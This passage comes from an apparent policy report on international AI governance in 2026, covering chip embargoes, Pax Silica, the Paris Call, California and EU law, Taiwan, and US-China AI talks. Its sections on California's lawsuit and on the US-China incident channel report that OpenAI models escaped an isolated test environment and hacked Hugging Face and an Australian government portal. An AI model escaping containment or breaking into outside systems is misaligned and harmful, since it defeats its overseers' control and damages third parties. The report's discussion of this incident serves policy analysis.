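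An embargo would also work slowly. American companies would keep the chips they already had, which last for several years, and TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a company could do with one chip what had taken 27. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms, but a coalition of other countries could not impose that ban inside the United States.

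Members would have more influence as customers. Alphabet and Microsoft each earn about half of their revenue outside the United States, a far larger share than the 1 per cent of exports that alarmed the chemical industry in 1997. If certified countries refused uncertified AI products, American companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a certificate. But those countries run their offices, hospitals and public services on American software, whereas the ozone treaty's members could manage without outsiders' CFCs.

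### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has meanwhile been organising the same suppliers for a different purpose, through a group called Pax Silica. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* dates the group's founding declaration to 11 December 2025 and lists Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Singapore, Australia and the Netherlands among the founders, with Taiwan, Canada and the EU as guests. However, Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the Netherlands joined in June 2026, along with the EU, Germany and Greece.

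On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed that protecting the supply chains for AI is "a shared endeavor". The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers software, materials, knowledge, manufacturing equipment, ports, energy and communications. It also provides for working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on subjects including supply chains, security and the adoption of AI. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

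The declaration is not a treaty. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies or binding system of export limits against China. It adds that some EU governments find Washington's rules too broad and fear for their freedom to regulate technology. Any signatory could still join an AI accord that Washington disliked.

In practice, though, Pax Silica makes a chip embargo against the United States much less likely. Once the proposed working groups start, the governments that would have to design an embargo will be discussing with Washington how to keep the same technologies from hostile powers. India, whose population the middle-power plan almost requires, has signed Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute adds that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position, even though it has ASML.

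The coalition could not simply use existing export-control bodies. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the four main international regimes for controlling sensitive exports work by consensus. The United States is a founding member of all four, so it could block any measure aimed at itself.

Pax Silica would be far more useful if Washington wanted an AI treaty and China were the holdout. The group's members, with Taiwan, control nearly every step in making advanced chips. But the ozone treaty's restrictions on a country ended the day it joined, while Pax Silica offers China no such way out. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes its aim as competing with China. The United States has also limited chip sales to China since 2022 without offering to lift the limits in return for safety commitments. These limits have slowed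 Chinese developers and encouraged Chinese chipmakers, but they give Beijing no reason to join an AI treaty.

### Retaliation, and what might answer it

The closest recent test of a penalty on an absent United States is a tax agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries, with the Biden administration's support, agreed that large companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate. If a company's home country collected less, other members could collect part of the difference. Congress never adopted the rules, so American companies were exposed to this top-up tax. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a punitive tax on investors from countries that applied it. That June the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped its proposal. In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the agreement accepted the exemption.

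The members gave way within weeks, even though they had a signed agreement, laws already in force and a penalty much milder than a trade ban. An AI coalition would face the same threat, and Washington could add tariffs or withdraw military protection. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the president now faces some limits on imposing tariffs, and that interest in collective action is growing, including Canadian efforts to link the Pacific trade group with the EU. Governments might accept greater losses to prevent a catastrophe than to collect a tax, but only if they believed the danger was real.

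China can retaliate differently, by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and for parts of chipmaking machines. When it announced sweeping controls on them in October 2025, Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend for a year both the new Chinese controls and an American rule that had extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. A group of middle powers would find it hard to get better terms than the world's largest economy did.

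Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, cites this kind of pressure as a reason for the project. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he complained that "dependency is being used as a leash". New mines and refineries would reduce that dependency but take years to build. Middle powers could make the same complaint about their reliance on American chips and software, since Helberg also wants American-led systems to become "the global default".

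That ambition suggests what members of an AI accord could offer Washington instead of threats. The Multilateral Fund worked because it gave China and India money they needed. The United States does not need money, but it does want foreign markets. Members could agree that one certificate, issued by an American regulator that met the common standards, would let a product into every member country without further tests. American companies would gain from joining, and Washington would not have to accept foreign inspectors. The founders could also copy the 1997 countdown by setting a date, two or three years ahead, after which uncertified products would need separate approval in each country. Each member could justify that as an ordinary safety rule, which would make it harder to portray as an attack on the United States.

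## Can companies, US states, the EU and Taiwan be bound while Washington stays out?

While Washington stays out of an AI accord, the accord's members can still seek commitments from American companies and from California, where many of those companies are based. They can also rely on the EU, which regulates foreign firms that sell there, and on Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced chips. None of the four has a state's ordinary standing in treaty law, so each needs a different legal instrument.

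| Actor | What can bind it | Who enforces it | How Washington could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Public pledges, contracts and consumer law | Customers, state attorneys general, courts | Override the state laws, or punish the company |
| California | Its own laws, which it can align with foreign rules | State officials and courts | Pass a federal statute, or sue |
| EU | Treaties in its own name, and EU law | The European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice | Cannot undo it, but can retaliate |
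| Taiwan | Its own laws, and special forms of membership | Its own agencies and some international bodies | Use its influence over Taiwan's defence and chip industry |

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a political declaration that companies as well as governments could sign. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

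The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has what seems to be an earlier list, which leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society groups. The Canadian version asks for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) from the Élysée, the French president's office, adds verification.

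The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Their promise on outside testing is weaker. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already picks its own testers can probably keep doing so. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. Everyone agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format.

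The declaration's strictest commitment is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The signatories did not specify which country's authorities. An American company could reasonably read this as American authorities, and Washington would then decide how much the commitment requires without having signed anything. If it means the authorities of every country where the company operates, the commitment adds little, because the company has to obey local law anyway.

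*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties either. The criticism is fair, but the promise of a shutdown mechanism that works during training is more specific than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, and an outsider could at least ask a company to demonstrate it.

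The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. The Élysée's list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU writes most of the AI rules that apply in three of the signatory countries.

### The White House Accord

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, President Donald Trump had signed his own agreement with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. The monitoring must cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break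 into other systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories agreed on no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A strict auditor and a lenient one would both satisfy the text. The accord also gives no outside body the power to say that a company has broken its commitments.

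Still, the accord may matter more than its legal form suggests. Google, Meta and xAI joined it, though they are missing from the Paris Call. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A later claim that outside audits are impossible would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

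Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Microsoft signed in Paris but not at the White House, though its chief executive attended the meeting there. The two texts are compatible, and a foreign government could treat an auditor's report produced for the White House Accord as evidence that a company was keeping its Paris promises. The government would need to see the report, however, and the accord doesn't require auditors to report to anyone but the company's board.

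In August 2026 the leading companies met officials at the White House to settle how the government would regulate frontier models. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the government did not publish the rules, which annoyed smaller developers. Other countries can't judge whether American practice matches an international standard if they can't read the American rules.

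### How a company's promise can become enforceable

In California, a company can be sued for breaking a promise it made to the public. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws over press releases and letters defending the working conditions at its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court ruled that these statements were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false. The parties settled the following year. Private citizens can now bring such cases only if they have lost money or property, but the state's attorney general can sue without meeting that requirement.

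California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is using the same unfair competition law against OpenAI. He sued on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta also calls the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

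OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled yet. If Bonta wins the deception claim, companies that signed in Paris will have more reason to keep their promises, though they may also make vaguer ones next time. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that phrases such as "where appropriate" are too vague to be false.

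More simply, foreign governments such as Canada or Britain could write the Paris commitments into their contracts for AI services. A company that ignored the commitments would then be in breach of contract, whatever Washington did.

Washington cannot cancel a company's promise to France, but it can penalize the company for keeping it. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. A company with large federal contracts would presumably hesitate to accept an international limit that the government disliked.

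### California, Quebec and the Compact Clause

The Constitution forbids US states to make treaties, and its Compact Clause forbids them to make "any Agreement or Compact with another State, or with a foreign Power" unless Congress consents. Read literally, the clause covers almost any deal. But in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893) the Supreme Court reasoned that states need consent only for agreements that could increase their political power and weaken the federal government's.

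California tested this with its carbon market, in which companies must hold a permit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit and can buy and sell the permits. Since January 2014 California and the Canadian province of Quebec have recognised each other's permits. In October 2019 the Trump administration sued, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy.

The federal judge, William Shubb, ruled for California twice in 2020. In March he found that the agreement with Quebec was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. It set up no joint regulator, left California free to change its own rules, and did not stop either side from leaving, as Ontario had done in the summer of 2018 after joining at the start of that year. In July he rejected the argument that the link interfered with the president's control of foreign affairs, because the government had not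 identified a clear federal policy that the link obstructed. The government appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the case in 2021, so no higher court has ruled on it.

These rulings would give California considerable room to act on AI. It could recognise safety tests by a British or Japanese institute, which could in turn recognise tests carried out in California. It could also copy an accord's rules into state law without signing anything, and the Compact Clause would then hardly apply. But the features that led the court to uphold the Quebec agreement also make it easy to abandon. An AI agreement with a joint inspectorate and a fixed term would bind California more firmly, but it would probably need the consent of Congress.

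The argument about foreign affairs could also go the other way in a future case. California once required insurance companies to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, to help Holocaust survivors make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four, because President Bill Clinton had made agreements with European governments to settle such claims in a different way. If a president agreed with China that neither country would require a certain test, that agreement might displace a Californian law requiring it. A general dislike of "global governance" would probably be a weaker basis for displacing state law, because it is much vaguer than Clinton's agreements were.

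### California's AI laws and the attempts to override them

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which few other laws cover. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for these companies.

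Two more laws followed in September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029, avoid conflicts of interest and keep records for ten years. SB 813 lets the state certify some auditors as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit can reduce a developer's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that told officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies. Accord members that wanted inspectors in American laboratories might find it easier to recognise California's auditors than to send their own.

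California has mixed interests in enforcing AI rules. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That gives the state a reason to go easy on both companies, though Bonta still sued OpenAI. Newsom wants federal rules. "The federal government must step forward," he said when he signed the audit laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

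Federal law prevails over state law, so Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws by passing a statute. It has not yet agreed on one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration has therefore tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already displaces some state rules. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to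 override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Butler is probably right about the law, since an executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. But the pressure can work before any judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In November the department announced a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which absorbed its earlier AI task force. The new task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

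The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its original version would have barred new state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects on which California could most usefully copy an international accord. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, now wants it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, but her Republican co-author has not agreed.

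Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats can block a bill that would preempt California's laws, but 56 senators are too few to end debate or override Trump's veto. The most likely outcome until January 2029 may be no federal statute, which would leave the state laws in force and the lawsuits continuing.

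Some state leaders are willing to leave the risks an AI accord would mostly address to the federal government. In November, governors of both parties asked Congress to let states protect consumers, workers and children while Washington handles national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington, though he opposes a proposal to block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

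### The EU as treaty party and regulator

The EU can join, in its own name, treaties that allow it to. It is a party to the law of the sea convention and the Paris Agreement, and it has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. Once it joins a treaty, EU law requires its institutions and member states to comply. If a member state doesn't, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2004, the Court ruled against France for failing to control a power station's discharges into a Mediterranean lagoon, as required by a treaty that both France and the EU had joined. No comparable outside court can issue treaty rulings against the United States that American judges would be expected to enforce.

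The EU is also a steadier treaty member than the United States has been, because a new government in Paris or Warsaw cannot take it out of an agreement. But member states may not make treaties on their own that would affect common EU rules, a principle the EU's Court of Justice set out in 1971. Finland, France and the Netherlands could sign the Paris Call as a political declaration, but they would probably need the EU's participation to turn the declaration's sections on frontier models into a treaty.

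For American companies the EU matters more as a regulator. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The strictest duties apply to developers of models presumed to carry "systemic risk", which includes those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

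The Commission can demand information about a model and access to it, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the largest penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. The limit is 7 per cent for AI practices that the Act bans outright, such as some kinds of manipulation. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining model developers in August 2026.

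The Act also gives voluntary promises some legal weight. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they are meeting their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it, so refusing only means it has to prove compliance another way. The Paris Call is not backed by a law that binds the companies that stayed out.

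Washington cannot repeal the AI Act, so it would have to deter the EU from enforcing it. It has already tried this with the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission fined Elon Musk's company X €120 million under that law in December 2025, and later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The EU had gone ahead with the fine, but the other G7 countries gave way quickly when Congress threatened them over the minimum tax on companies. Whether the EU would enforce the AI Act or give way probably depends on how large the fine is and what else Europe needs from Washington at the time, including weapons for Ukraine.

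Companies can also avoid the Act by not selling in Europe. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, complaining that regulation was unpredictable. Few companies would give up the whole European market, but they can delay a model's release there or offer a weaker version. The Act mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only inside its American offices. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased.

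### Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it and few countries recognise it as a state. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official records of many treaties, has since refused to accept Taiwan's ratifications. An AI treaty negotiated through the UN would therefore almost certainly leave out TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

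Taiwan sometimes binds itself to treaties it cannot join. In 2009 its legislature approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and passed a law giving the covenant force in Taiwan's courts. The UN rejected the ratification, so the government invited foreign experts to Taipei to review its record instead. Taiwan has the same duties at home as a party would, but no other government can hold it to them, and its legislature can repeal the law.

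An accord can admit members other than states if its founders define membership broadly enough. The WTO admits states and any "separate customs territory" that controls its own foreign trade. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China, under the name Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. It has the full rights and duties of a member, and in 2016 it won most of a case against Canada over tariffs on steel pipe.

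Fisheries negotiators found another way to include Taiwan because it has one of the largest fishing fleets on the high seas, and catch limits that left it out would have failed. The 2000 convention on tuna in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" agree in writing to be bound. Taiwan takes part in the decisions of the convention's commission under the name Chinese Taipei, and disputes involving it can go to binding arbitration. New Zealand keeps the treaty's records, so the question of Taiwan's status never reaches the UN Secretary-General.

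These arrangements can be effective. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna decided in 2005 to cut Taiwan's catch limit for bigeye tuna by about 70 per cent because of illegal fishing, although Taiwan was not a full member. Taiwan scrapped more than a hundred vessels. In 2015 the EU warned that it might ban Taiwanese fish, and Taiwan passed stricter laws the following year. The EU lifted the warning in 2019.

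An AI treaty could copy the Pacific formula by letting any "chip-producing economy" accept its rules in writing, with a depositary other than the UN. China would object to anything that made Taiwan look like a state. It accepted Taiwan in the WTO and the Pacific tuna commission, but in both cases other members badly wanted Taiwan to join, and the name Taiwan used avoided the question of its status. If Beijing refused, members could make unofficial agreements with Taipei through their trade offices there, as many governments already do. They would also need to exempt Taiwan from any ban on selling chipmaking machines to outsiders, or the treaty would cut off the factories its members most needed to supervise.

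Washington has more influence over Taiwan than over any of the other three. It is Taiwan's main supplier of weapons, and its export rules apply to foreign factories that use American technology, which is why TSMC stopped making chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. In the late 1980s Washington forced Taiwan to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme after a senior scientist defected with evidence of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still visit Taiwan under a 1971 agreement to which the United States is a party. That arrangement is a good model for chip inspections if Washington supports them, but if it doesn't, it could use the same influence to block them.

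### What these routes miss

Almost none of this applies to military and intelligence work. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU leaves national security to its member states. The White House Accord covers companies' own models and places no limits on the government that signed it. The Paris Call does not mention armed forces. The Constitution prevents California from regulating federal agencies.

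A company that works for the armed forces can share some of that protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. A developer sued over a military model would certainly try this defence. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

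Secret government projects are harder still to bind. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, yet Vice President Harry Truman learned its purpose only when he became president in April 1945. A government that trained a frontier model on its own computers would sell nothing in Europe and make no public promises. Whistleblower channels like those in the Paris Call would do little for an employee who faced prison for revealing classified information. TSMC might notice an unusually large order of chips, but it would not know what they were used to compute, and the government could take over chips that a private company had already bought.

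The federal government could also turn a private project into a public one. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to put government orders first. A laboratory that had accepted an international limit on training could then receive an order for a model that exceeded the limit. Its directors could challenge the order in court, but their voluntary pledge to France would be no defence against a valid federal order.

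## Should other states go ahead, or wait for Washington and Beijing?

Only a government can limit its own secret AI projects, and the most advanced ones are likely to be American or Chinese. That is a good reason for other states to let Washington and Beijing agree on something first. But they could wait for years, and the two powers would have no duty to consult anyone else about the terms. Willing states could instead write an accord now and hope that the great powers join later, or both groups could work at the same time on different subjects.

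### Great powers first: the 1963 test ban

American, Soviet and British negotiators began discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958, and by early 1963 they were stuck on inspections. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered three. Only underground tests seemed to need inspectors, because distant instruments could not always tell them from earthquakes. So the negotiators left underground tests out and banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in ten days that July. It took effect in October, and about a hundred other countries signed it within months.

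France and China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Beijing called it a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of its three founders. China exploded its first bomb a year later, and the two countries carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests between them after 1963. France stopped atmospheric testing in 1974 and China in 1980, but neither has joined the treaty.

The treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because its founders had carried out nearly all the earlier atmospheric tests and never resumed them. This is the best argument for letting the great powers go first on AI. If American and Chinese developers build nearly all the most capable models, an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the danger from the start, and anyone else's refusal would matter less for some years.

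The main weakness of this approach is that the founders write the treaty to suit themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests. They and Britain also kept control of the text, since any amendment needs the consent of all three. In January 1991 many of the other parties tried to extend the ban to underground tests, but the attempt failed because the United States and Britain opposed it.

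### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China have agreed on much less about AI, and only part of it is in writing.

| Subject | American record | Chinese record | State of play in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Official account of the meeting | Official account of the meeting | A shared view, with no means of checking |
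| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | White House statement | Foreign ministry statement | Agreed, but not known to be working |
| Dialogue on AI, September 2026 | White House statement | Foreign ministry statement | Next exchange was due in November |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Television interview | General call for human control of AI | In no written statement |

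Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He excluded chip export controls from the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Days later, President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments announced the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and their accounts broadly match, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

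On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the two sides had defined an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

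Washington and Moscow were more precise about their hotline in 1963. Their memorandum of 20 June specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the machines at each end, and the line was working by 30 August. But a working line doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

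The case for the channel is still strong. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed to the OpenAI agents that had hacked into outside websites. If American agents got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, he wrote, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. A prompt message could prevent a dangerous misreading without limiting either country's AI. But the agents had also hacked an Australian government data portal, and a channel between the United States and China would not help Australia.

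The understanding reached in Shenzhen on 19 November rests on weaker evidence. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general.

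Under the broader of Bessent's two versions, humans would have to be involved in every military decision made with AI, including each time a drone selects a target. Under the narrower one, a general could approve an offensive and leave the individual strikes to machines. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers an officer who approves a recommendation in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

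The 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, called it the first kind of nuclear agreement the United States had reached with China, as quoted in CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*.

None of this slows the race. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week. According to Mint, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but The Straits Times reported that in September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Trump's confidence in that lead to make him more willing to talk, but considers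 an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Willing states first: the 2017 nuclear ban

In 2017, states that did not want to wait for the nuclear powers negotiated their own treaty at the UN in less than four months. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Governments adopted it by 122 votes to 1. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties.

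None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and none has joined it. On the day of the vote to adopt it, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did "not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". In October 2020, as the treaty approached the 50 ratifications it needed, Washington wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017.

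The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was designed to let nuclear-armed states join later. They can dismantle their weapons first, or join and then destroy them on an agreed schedule, which the parties limited to ten years in 2022. The terms are reasonable, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, because these states object to giving up their weapons at all.

Supporters of the nuclear ban expected it to change opinion before it changed arsenals, and five years in force is a short time for that. They also kept the text strict, which they could not have done if the nuclear powers had joined the negotiations. The main weakness of going first is that the members may regulate only themselves. An AI accord could have more effect because its members are the AI companies' customers, while the ban's members had no similar leverage over the nuclear powers.

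### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to lead willing states on AI while keeping the great powers involved. In 2027 it takes over from the United States as president of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in September 2026 that AI would be central to the presidency and offered Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

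On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

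The plan has two stages, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. The first would set technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, many of which they are already discussing or developing. The second would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which some in the British government expect the United States, China or both to resist. One senior figure familiar with the talks proposed something like a "coalition of the willing". Another said that success would be an enormous victory for the middle powers.

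Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger infraestructuras críticas* (2026). Washington wanted that cooperation, and President George W. Bush hosted the first G20 leaders' summit in November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed. But on AI, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that the White House has been pressing the G20's members not to set up new oversight bodies.

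On 2 September every G20 member, including Britain, China and Russia, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". These non-binding guidelines call for sector-by-sector rules and no new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Trump planned to present them to G20 leaders in Miami for formal adoption. Burnham could hardly propose an international agency a year after his government had endorsed that text. A compact carried out by existing national bodies would be consistent with the principles.

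*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) found nine years of cooperative G20 documents on AI under successive presidencies. This record supports Burnham's choice of forum, but states may have agreed to the documents because they require so little.

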